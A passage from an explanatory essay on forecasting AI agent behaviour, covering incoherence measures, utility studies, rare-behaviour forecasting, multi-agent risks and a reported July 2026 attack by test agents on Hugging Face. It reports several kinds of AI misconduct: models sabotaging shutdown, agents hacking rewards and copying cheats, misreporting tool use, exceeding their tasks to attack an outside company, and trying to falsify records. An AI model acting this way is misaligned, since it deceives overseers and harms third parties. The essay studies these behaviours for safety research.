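| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The agents in the first and last rows are equally variable, since each departs from its usual result one time in ten. But the better agent's incoherence score is nine times higher. For the software tasks, Hägele and colleagues applied this calculation to each of the many tests that check a repair.

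The measure can also fall over a whole set of tests as a model improves. Suppose a small model passes each of ten tests 80% of the time, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.8. A larger model always passes nine of them and always fails the tenth. The larger model is more accurate, and its error-incoherence is 0 because it fails the same test every time. This could be why errors on easy questions became more consistent as models got larger.

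Graham and colleagues found a similar problem in the multiple-choice version. If a model's most common answer is correct, the formula counts nearly all the error as variance rather than bias. When they ran made-up answers through the original code, a hypothetical model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1.000, the maximum, while one that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125.

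They then reanalysed the original data with four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, while error-incoherence was higher for the largest model in two of the three. The rise in error-incoherence with size on hard questions could therefore result from better accuracy alone, so it is poor evidence that larger models behave more erratically. The narrower claim can still be true, because inconsistency may account for a greater share of a larger model's few remaining errors even if the model wavers less overall.

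Accuracy cannot so easily explain why error-incoherence rises with the length of reasoning. Models do worse on questions they reason about for longer, but on a single test a lower success rate would reduce error-incoherence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one, which would be a property of the questions rather than the models. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question does not rule this out. Whatever its cause, the association is useful for predicting an agent's behaviour if it also holds for the tasks the agent will do.

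### The dispute over what it means

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects to the paper's conclusions more than to its arithmetic. Under the paper's measure, a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent even though it rarely failed, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as coherent. RobertM also points out that the small networks in the optimiser experiment were biased because they lacked ability. This differs from the danger people worry about, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal.

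Members of the Hot Mess team replied in the discussion under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. They agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured, that some of their writing overstated the implications, and that their blog post needed revision. But they defended the central idea that if a powerful model's errors are mostly variance, a wrong goal that appears in one run is less likely to appear in the next, so the model is less likely to keep pursuing it. They also expect measured trends to predict the errors of future systems better than thought experiments do.

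That defence is reasonable for errors similar to those measured. But a model has nothing to gain from following a consistent policy when it answers a multiple-choice question about disconnection. A rare failure can also matter more than the average one. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about length but argues that the single measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

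### Do models have coherent preferences?

Research on "utility engineering" seems to point the other way. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues gave language models thousands of choices between two options, such as saving lives in one country or another. They then fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness. Each option has an average value μ and a spread σ, and the probability of choosing A over B is:

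P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) ÷ √(σA² + σB²))

Φ converts the difference into a probability. If A's average value is 1, B's is 0 and each σ² is 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose A about 84% of the time. Graham and colleagues report in their review of this work that the formula fitted larger models' choices better than smaller ones'. Larger models thus behaved more as if they had a single scale of values.

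Critics found that the preferences shift when the question changes. Khan and colleagues (2025) added a neutral option, and GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Without that option, a model with no preference still has to name a country, so faint associations with the names may decide the answer. Ajayi and colleagues (2026) edited the options. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A, but models at every level of capability often did not. Trhlik and colleagues (2026) found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on its current task, and Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that stated preferences did not predict behaviour on real tasks.

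The last result matters most for prediction, because an observer wants to know what an agent will do, not which option it would choose in a questionnaire. The critics do not show that models lack stable tendencies. Leading models answered Graham and colleagues' clear questions very consistently, although many of these resemble questions that developers train models to answer well. A model may reliably advise against drunk driving but have no settled ranking of countries.

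The wording of a prompt can also make a model appear to have its own goal. Schlatter and colleagues told models to solve a series of problems and to allow themselves to be shut down, and some models often sabotaged the shutdown program. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found in 2025 that this resistance largely disappeared when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. Much of the apparent self-preservation seems to have come from conflicting instructions, which the models resolved differently from run to run.

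### Why the difference matters for prediction

An agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal is easier to predict once its goal is known, but the error is hard to discover. Someone who knows that the CoinRun agent heads for the right-hand end can predict its route on a level nobody has tried. However, a million runs with the coin in its usual place would not reveal the error, because the tester has to change the situation in the right way, in this case by moving the coin.

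Repetition helps when an agent's behavior is erratic. A tester can run the same task many times to estimate how often the agent fails, but cannot predict which run will fail or how. Combining several attempts can also reduce errors. If a hospital agent correctly judges whether a patient still needs surgery 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, a majority vote of three attempts is right 89.6% of the time. If a steady tendency makes it right only 20% of the time, the same vote lowers that to 10.4%. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced variance but left bias unchanged. They note that this remedy is often impractical for agents, which usually cannot undo their actions and try again. A hospital would have to take the vote before it cancels the operation and gives the slot to someone else.

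Hägele and colleagues distinguish two sources of bias. A model may depart from the objective its developers trained it on, or that objective may differ from what the developers wanted. They believe their tasks involved little of the second problem, because a correct answer or a passed test was close to what they wanted. They worry that with a badly chosen objective, the second problem would account for most of the error as models improve, since better training brings a model closer to its objective even if the objective is wrong. A more capable hospital agent trained to minimise the number of names on a surgery waiting list would make fewer random mistakes and shorten the list more reliably, including by removing patients who still need surgery.

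## Does past behaviour show what an agent will do next?

A hospital manager who has watched an agent schedule operations for a year has a good idea of what it will do on an ordinary Monday. The manager can predict its behaviour less well after the hospital merges with another, or once the agent has a new tool. The CoinRun agent's record was excellent until the researchers moved the coin. How much a record reveals about new situations is partly a mathematical question, and in a few cases developers have compared their forecasts with what a model later did.

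### What an observer can infer from an agent's choices

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine an observer who sees an agent's inputs, its choices and the results, but not the model of the world that guides the choices. They assume that the agent always picks the option it expects to do best, and that it has correct beliefs about what each option leads to in the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer must predict the agent's choice after something in that environment changes.

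The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, called 0 and 1, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Doctors want to use it for patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two in five patients have that level without the drug. The observer knows how often each treatment works for those patients and for everyone else, but has never seen a patient on the second drug.

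Suppose there are five equally common kinds of patient. The table shows two models of the world that the AI might have learned. Each pair of answers gives whether the patient recovers on treatment 0 and on treatment 1, in that order.

| Kind of patient | Has the fixed level anyway? | Without the drug (both models) | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no, yes | no, yes | no, yes |
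| 2 | no | no, yes | no, no | yes, no |
| 3 | no | yes, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| 4 | yes | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| 5 | no | no, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| Success rate | | 2/5, 3/5 | 1/5, 4/5 | 4/5, 2/5 |

The two models make the same predictions about everything the observer has seen. Without the drug, treatment 1 has the better success rate under both models, so an AI with either one would prefer it. With the drug, an AI with model A would still prefer treatment 1, but an AI with model B would switch to treatment 0.

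Other models fit the record too, so Bellot and colleagues work out the whole range of possibilities. Patients who have the fixed level anyway make up 2/5 of the total, and all of them recover on treatment 1. The record doesn't show what the AI expects for the other 3/5 once they take the drug. Its expected success rate for treatment 1 could therefore be anything from 2/5 to 1. By the same reasoning, its expected success rate for treatment 0 lies between 1/5 and 4/5. The AI's preference for treatment 1 is the first rate minus the second:

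lowest possible preference = 2/5 − 4/5 = −0.4

highest possible preference = 1 − 1/5 = +0.8

The AI would choose treatment 1 if the number is positive and treatment 0 if it is negative. The range includes both positive and negative numbers, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The record still narrowed the range, which would have been −1 to +1 without it.

### Weak and strong predictability

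Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one of its options, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety. A manager may not mind which patient an agent books first, as long as it certainly won't cancel an urgent operation.

Their first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out an option, d*, after a change that fixes some variable at the value z. There must be another option, d, that the agent would prefer even if d turned out as badly as the record allows and d* turned out as well as it allows:

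worst case for d = E_d × a_d ÷ (a_d + b_d)

best case for d* = (E_d* × a_d* + b_d*) ÷ (a_d* + b_d*)

d* is ruled out if: worst case for d − best case for d* > 0

a_d is the share of the agent's past choices of d in which the variable already had the value z and the case looked the same to the agent as the new one does (for instance, a patient of the same age). E_d is the average result in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1, and b_d is the share of past choices of d in which the variable had some other value. The medical AI knows nothing special about its patients, so a and b add up to 1 for each treatment and each denominator is 1. For treatment 1 against treatment 0, the formula gives 1 × 0.4 − (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6) = −0.4, as before.

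Prediction gets much easier when b is small, because little of the record comes from cases unlike the new one. Suppose that 90% of patients had the fixed level anyway, that 80% of all patients had that level and recovered on treatment 1, and that only 10% had it and recovered on treatment 0. The worst case for treatment 1 would then be 0.8, and the best case for treatment 0 would be 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The observer could rule out treatment 0, and because there are only two options, the AI would be strongly predictable.

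When the condition fails, there are always two models that fit the record but lead to different choices, so better analysis of the same record will not help. Unlike Rice's theorem, which limits what anyone can learn from a program's code, this limit applies to someone who has only a record of the program's behaviour. That person needs either more information about the agent or a more varied record.

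### What happens when the assumptions are relaxed

Real agents have some false beliefs and may not want exactly what the observer thinks they want. Bellot and colleagues recalculated the medical example to allow for this:

| What the observer assumes | Possible preference for treatment 1 |
|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs match the record and its goal is recovery | −0.4 to +0.8 |
| Its beliefs may differ from the record by up to 0.1 | −0.55 to +0.88 |
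| It has a substitute goal, which it counts as met in at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 to +0.82 |
| It has a substitute goal with no known link to recovery | −1 to +1 |

Small departures from the ideal therefore widen the range only a little. The last row shows the extreme case of a misaligned agent, in which the observer has no idea how the agent's goal relates to the intended one. The record is then no help in a new situation. An agent may also ignore small differences between options, in which case the observer can rule out an option only if another is better by more than the largest difference the agent would ignore.

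The observer also needs to know what has changed. In the medical example, everyone knows that the drug sets blood pressure to a particular level. Suppose instead that the AI learns only that patients at another hospital differ in some way. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer then can't rule anything out, whatever the record contains. Partial knowledge helps, but not always enough. When they moved the AI to older patients, 90% of whom were known to have the blood pressure in question, its preference for treatment 1 could still be anywhere from −0.55 to +1.

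Observing an agent in several environments narrows the range of what it might do next, and so does knowledge of cause and effect. Levine describes a more optimistic result by Richens, Everitt and Abel about agents that can pursue a wide variety of goals with many steps. An algorithm can use such an agent's choices to work out how it expects its environment to respond. If each goal chains together n sub-goals, the error in the extracted probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so making the chains four times as long halves the error.

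This doesn't contradict the medical example, because here the observer can set the agent many different goals instead of watching it pursue one. But the result depends on the agent's competence. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that where an agent isn't competent, an observer can construct a false model of the world that explains its behaviour just as well as the true one. The parts of the model that cover rare events are often the hardest to recover. A manager who tested the hospital agent on hundreds of tasks might learn what it expects on a normal day but very little about what it expects in an epidemic.

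### Predicting success instead of actions

Many people who use an agent don't need to know what it will do, only whether the result will be acceptable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes this as the thing to predict, and defines how unpredictable a system is by how badly the best available forecaster does:

unpredictability = the minimum, over all forecasters p̂ within a given budget, of the average of S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)

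In this formula, i is the task, s the system, u the user and V the quality being forecast, such as safety or correctness. The forecaster p̂ gives a probability for each value of V, v is the value that occurs, and S is a penalty for being wrong. A common penalty is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no result is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The budget includes data and computing power, so a system may be unpredictable to its users but fairly predictable to a company with millions of past cases.

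The paper illustrates the definition with six imaginary self-driving systems, A to F, that all have an average performance of 62.5%. System A's failures depend on how winding the road is, and system B's on how foggy it is. For C and D, a forecaster needs to know about both, while E and F fail in no simple pattern. Suppose one car always completes its journey on fairly straight roads and never on winding ones. Anyone with a map could forecast its journeys perfectly, for a Brier score of 0. If another car fails just as often but at random, the best forecast is a 62.5% chance of success every time, which gives an average score of 0.23.

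If a car is known to fail on winding roads, its owner can avoid them. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions in which a system predictably works, and argues that an unreliable system can still be useful if people know what those conditions are. Predictability isn't enough by itself, since a car that always crashes is also predictable.

### The General Scales study

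In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast whether a model would answer a given question correctly. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of the social sciences. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. A language model used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers gave the questions to 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right. A model with an ability of 2 in social science will probably fail a question that demands 4 on that scale, even if its ability in logical reasoning is 5.

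For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program to predict success from these ratings and from how hard the answer was to guess. They scored the program by the chance that it would rate a question the model got right as more likely to succeed than one the model got wrong. A program that used only the model's average score would score 0.5, the same as tossing a coin, and a perfect one would score 1.

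| Questions to forecast | Ranking accuracy | Average gap between forecast and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Tasks left out of the training data | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| Whole benchmarks left out of the training data | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

These are good results for a program that took four seconds to train. A fine-tuned language model given the questions themselves did equally well on familiar tasks, but it needed 300 hours on a graphics processor and scored lower on new tasks, at 0.79. Ratings of what a question demands therefore seem to remain useful on new tasks.

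Accuracy still falls as the questions become less like those in the record. On new benchmarks, it fell most for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Zhou and colleagues mainly blame gaps in their data, such as too few questions that even the best models get wrong, and expect broader data to close much of the difference. This is plausible, but they haven't shown it. The study also included few tasks that require a model to act and adapt over many steps, so it is better evidence about how models answer questions than about how an agent would run a waiting list.

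Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the same research, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. In the 2025 paper, GPT-4o's ranking accuracy is 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. A ranking accuracy of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the forecasts were right.

Average scores are easier to forecast than individual answers. Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Scales++*, used 16 of these scales to choose a varied sample of 0.25% of the questions on a well-known leaderboard. They could predict a model's overall score from its answers to the sample, to within 3.2 percentage points on average.

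### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

A test of a thousand requests will probably miss something a model does once in 100,000, but a popular model handles billions of requests a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to estimate such risks before anyone has seen the behaviour. Because a model's answers vary, even a request it almost always refuses has a small chance of producing a harmful answer. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability, and it can serve as an early warning.

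A few unusual requests account for much of the risk. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to follow a regular pattern:

−log Q(n) = C ÷ nᵏ

The constants C and k are estimated from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Under the formula, each tenfold increase in n divides −log Q(n) by the same number.

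Suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests. One in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the single worst has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Between those two points −log Q(n) has halved from 6 to 3 (using logarithms to base 10), so the developer keeps halving it:

| Requests (n) | −log Q(n) | Elicitation probability of the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
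| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0.75 | 18% |

The model may have refused every request in the test, but the developer should still expect 100,000 requests to include one that produces the instructions almost a fifth of the times it is sent. Even if each request had only a one-in-100,000 chance of producing them, the probability that at least one of the 100,000 would succeed is 63%.

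Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is useful for deciding whether a risk deserves attention, but a forecast of 1% could still mean a true figure anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

The researchers also tested misaligned choices by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of different standing instructions, for jobs in fields such as sales and medicine, and asking it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. The error rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had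 made the misaligned answer the likelier one. The model's answers also may not match what it does in real work.

The method extrapolates to more requests of the same kind. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the kind of request changes, as it does when attackers adapt their requests to whatever works or users find new uses for the model. For the hospital agent, the method could estimate how often a rare type of referral will lead to a wrongful deletion, if next year's referrals resemble this year's.

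### Do safety scores carry over?

Developers often summarise a model's safety with its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five benchmarks and found that the same model's score changes with how testers run the test. For agents, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) cites a study of 12 models in which four safety benchmarks agreed poorly with one another. In the paper's own analysis, the strongest link left after adjusting for models' general knowledge was between two measures of nearly the same thing, compliance with harmful requests.

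An agent can score highly for competence while acting unsafely. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent may complete a benchmark's tasks by bypassing security policies or skipping a step where it should have asked the user to confirm. A hospital that saw only the agent's score would not know it had done this. Models may also act differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

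### How forecasts compared with later conduct

The best evidence on whether tests predict conduct comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026). The researchers took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. To forecast a new model's behaviour, they cut conversations off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then counted how many replies fell into each of 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool. After the release, the researchers repeated the count on the new model's real conversations.

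The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.4 without looking at the outcomes, although the method included a change they had made after the model's release. Across several releases, they looked at the kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, which gave them only 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for OpenAI's usual tests, which were built from prompts that had caused trouble before. The forecast rates also tracked the real ones closely over a very wide range (a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale).

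A high correlation is easier to achieve than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. Williams and colleagues therefore compared the simulation with the simplest forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. It did better in the categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate in 8 of 11. When a new model is much like its predecessor, the predecessor's record is therefore about as good a guide as an elaborate simulation.

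Williams and colleagues' largest forecasting error involved calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and then behaves as if it had searched for something. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They traced most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live product, and estimate that without those differences their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The behaviour had first appeared with GPT-5.1, and rerunning the method on that model showed that it would have revealed the problem before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

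A model's rate of misbehaviour also changes after release. For a typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from one model to the next. Users' requests change with the seasons and the news, and OpenAI adjusts the model's standing instructions. Even a perfect measurement of last month's rate may therefore give a somewhat inaccurate prediction of next month's.

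The method can't reliably detect very rare failures. If something catastrophic happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, but they still recommend separate stress tests for the worst outcomes.

### Forecasting what agents will do

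Most of this evidence concerns chat, where a model replies and the user decides what to do next. Agents are harder to simulate because each step depends on files, websites and other systems that may have changed since the original conversation. Running an untested agent on the real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. On average, the forecasts were within about a factor of three of the real rates, which is impressive for such old data. But for the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as misrepresenting what the model had finished, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. The old conversations contain little of that kind of work.

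Williams and colleagues had more success with coding agents used by OpenAI's own staff. They used a language model to simulate the agents' tools, giving it a copy of the code as it stood at the time and examples of the tools' earlier responses. Another model did no better than chance at telling the simulated sessions from real ones. When they simulated a model already in use, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. They also forecast rates for its successor, GPT-5.5, but did not report how accurate those forecasts were.

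OpenAI has begun to publish forecasts before release. In the safety report for GPT-5.5, known as a system card, OpenAI estimated what share of the model's outputs would break each of its content rules. It expected the real rates to be lower because other safeguards would block some of those outputs. In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that when working as an agent on coding tasks, the model was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions nobody had asked for, though it rarely did so. Anyone with access to records of the model's use could later check whether that was also true after release.

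A hospital could run such a test by replaying last year's referrals to a new agent and counting the wrongful deletions. The count would be a reasonable forecast for another year of similar referrals. But it would be a poor guide to what the agent might do with a tool its predecessor never had, because nothing in last year's referrals would have given the agent a reason to use it.

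## What happens when many agents act together?

Replaying last year's referrals tests one agent at a time. A health service might run a thousand agents, which would read one another's notes, compete for the same operating sessions and react to the same waiting-time figures. Someone who could accurately predict how each agent behaves on its own might still be badly wrong about how the group behaves.

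### One flaw in a thousand agents

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run an agent that fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about ten agents fail on a typical day, and more than 25 fail on only about one day in 60,000. Now suppose the agents fail only because of a shared flaw, such as misreading a date format that turns up on 1% of days. The average is still ten failures a day, but all 1,000 agents fail on the days the format turns up and none fail on the others.

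Most real groups lie between these extremes. If n is the number of agents, p the chance that each one fails and ρ the correlation between the failures of any two, the typical distance from the average is:

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

| Correlation (ρ) | Average failures a day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
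| 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be very hard to notice by comparing two agents, yet across a thousand it more than triples the spread. Testing one agent would not reveal it either, because that agent fails on 1% of days in every row. Shared flaws also weaken safeguards that rely on having many agents, such as majority votes, which help only if the voters make different mistakes.

Copies of one model are likely to share flaws. In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, Eryk Salvaggio warns that a thousand copies may all repeat one mistake instead of catching it. But copies don't always behave alike. When Cloos and colleagues ran 13 copies of one model on identical islands, the copies learned different skills.

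### Feedback, conflict and collusion

Agents can produce a bad result by reacting to one another, even if none of them is flawed. Suppose 100 referral agents each send one patient a day to whichever of two hospitals has the shorter queue, and each hospital treats 50 patients a day. Hospital A starts with 90 people waiting and hospital B with 110. On the first day all 100 patients go to A, which leaves 140 waiting there and 60 at B. On the second day they all go to B, the queues return to 90 and 110, and the cycle repeats. A single agent following this rule would have made the queues more equal. Trading programs that react to one another's sales can form a similar loop.

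*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) states that safety tests of single agents cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks between agents. This is a fair warning about agents whose rules nobody can write down, but it is too strong for the two hospitals, because anyone who knows the rule and the number of agents can calculate the cycle.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and colleagues, is the usual classification of these dangers. It distinguishes three ways a group of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents get in each other's way, as when two agents book the same operating theatre. In conflict, they work against each other, perhaps by hoarding theatre sessions for their own hospitals. In collusion, they cooperate at someone else's expense, for example by agreeing to charge insurers more. Hammond and colleagues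 also list seven conditions that can lead to these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, weak security between agents, and emergent agency, in which a group starts to act like an agent in its own right.

According to *Institutional AI* (2026), common standards and better error handling can reduce miscoordination because miscoordinated agents are failing to achieve their goals. Conflict and collusion are harder to prevent because they can serve the agents' goals.

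### How cheating spreads

Agents can also copy each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments on six leading models. Vaid preregistered each experiment, recording its design, sample size and a predicted range of results before running it. Every agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed that test. Agents had instructions not to trick the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made its code pass the faulty test.

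When Vaid tested agents working alone, they cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams shared a record of their submissions, which marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rates like these make a team much harder to forecast than one agent. If each of 16 agents has a 4% chance of cheating without an example, there is a 48% chance that at least one cheats in the first round. If none does, the team looks honest, but if one does and the test accepts its code, about 14 of the other 15 will probably cheat in the next round. These two outcomes are almost equally likely, and a forecast of the average number of cheats would match neither of them.

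The first cheat depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. In the teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Lone agents that read the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that had an empty record and did not see the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

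Rejecting cheats reduced copying but did not stop it. When a note in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy an accepted cheat because it signals that the group permits cheating and because it shows them code that works. The note's effect supports the first explanation, and the copying of rejected cheats supports the second.

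Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. In teams whose record had no labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. A single warning in the team's chat reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. How far cheating spreads can therefore depend on the task.

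Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time, even with nothing in the record to copy. Agents that had started with an empty record cheated 32% of the time. When a fresh agent took over using only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time, so most of the effect ended with the conversation.

Models differed too. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. As in Gray Swan's tests of single agents, which company developed a model is a poor predictor of how it behaves.

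### From experiments to the world

In 2026, other researchers studied conformity, collusion and the spread of ideas in artificial groups of agents. Such experiments can show that an effect is possible and what strengthens it, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens outside the experiment. The experimenter decides what the agents can see, which rules they face and when the experiment stops, while a real hospital also has managers, patients and auditors who may step in. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used only programming problems with a faulty test, and ran the networks with a single model. How often a first cheat arises among agents at work is still unknown.

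The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 answers part of this objection, because nobody planted the first misstep and the agents broke into a real company's systems. But the incident began as a test, and what we can conclude from it depends heavily on the test's conditions.

### What the Hugging Face agents were told to do

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the test, called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

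*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

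Most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the group, so an accurate forecast of the typical agent's behavior could still have missed the incident.

### What they came to aim at

The agents' aims shifted over several days. Those with impossible tasks first asked each other for help and shared ideas for cheating. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they got the answer, so they tried to find out how the scoring worked and to make their cheating look legitimate. Many hoped to find clues on Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI found that the attack did not improve their scores.

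Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Access to the scoring program or information about it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining credentials or infrastructure for shared use | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
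| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

These figures only partly fit Levine's description of the attack as a goal the agents got from another agent. One agent did start the search for a way into Hugging Face, and others followed, but only a quarter of this sample cited an assignment or a division of labour. Most had reasons connected with their own test. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

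The agents probably got further together than any of them would have alone. One agent took on a coordinating role and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments. The agents it recruited passed work on to others, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received an assignment that could be traced back to the coordinator. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. But agents also sometimes ignored requests to pause or disrupted each other's work.

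The agents also made each other more willing to go beyond their assigned tasks. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because its instructions did not cover attacking an outside company. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. A different agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned "task impossible, peers doing it". Vaid later measured a similar effect, in which agents seem to treat other agents' conduct as permission.

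More than 90% of the 533 agents active in the group while the attack was accelerating soon joined the attack. A few refused, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

### What Cotra had expected

Cotra later wrote that she had been wrong about the incident in five ways. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* summarises her account.

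Cotra had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that OpenAI had set them up as a team. She thought reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be a garbled description of something ordinary. She also believed the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers, but they could already produce the answers themselves. She was surprised that they were willing to sacrifice their own chances for the group, and that they tried to falsify records of what they had done.

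Cotra was interpreting a past event, not forecasting one, and at first she had only OpenAI's brief public statements and news reports to go on. Her mistakes still matter for prediction, because even an expert who knew the agents' assignment and the target of their attack inferred the wrong motive and underestimated how much the agents had cooperated.

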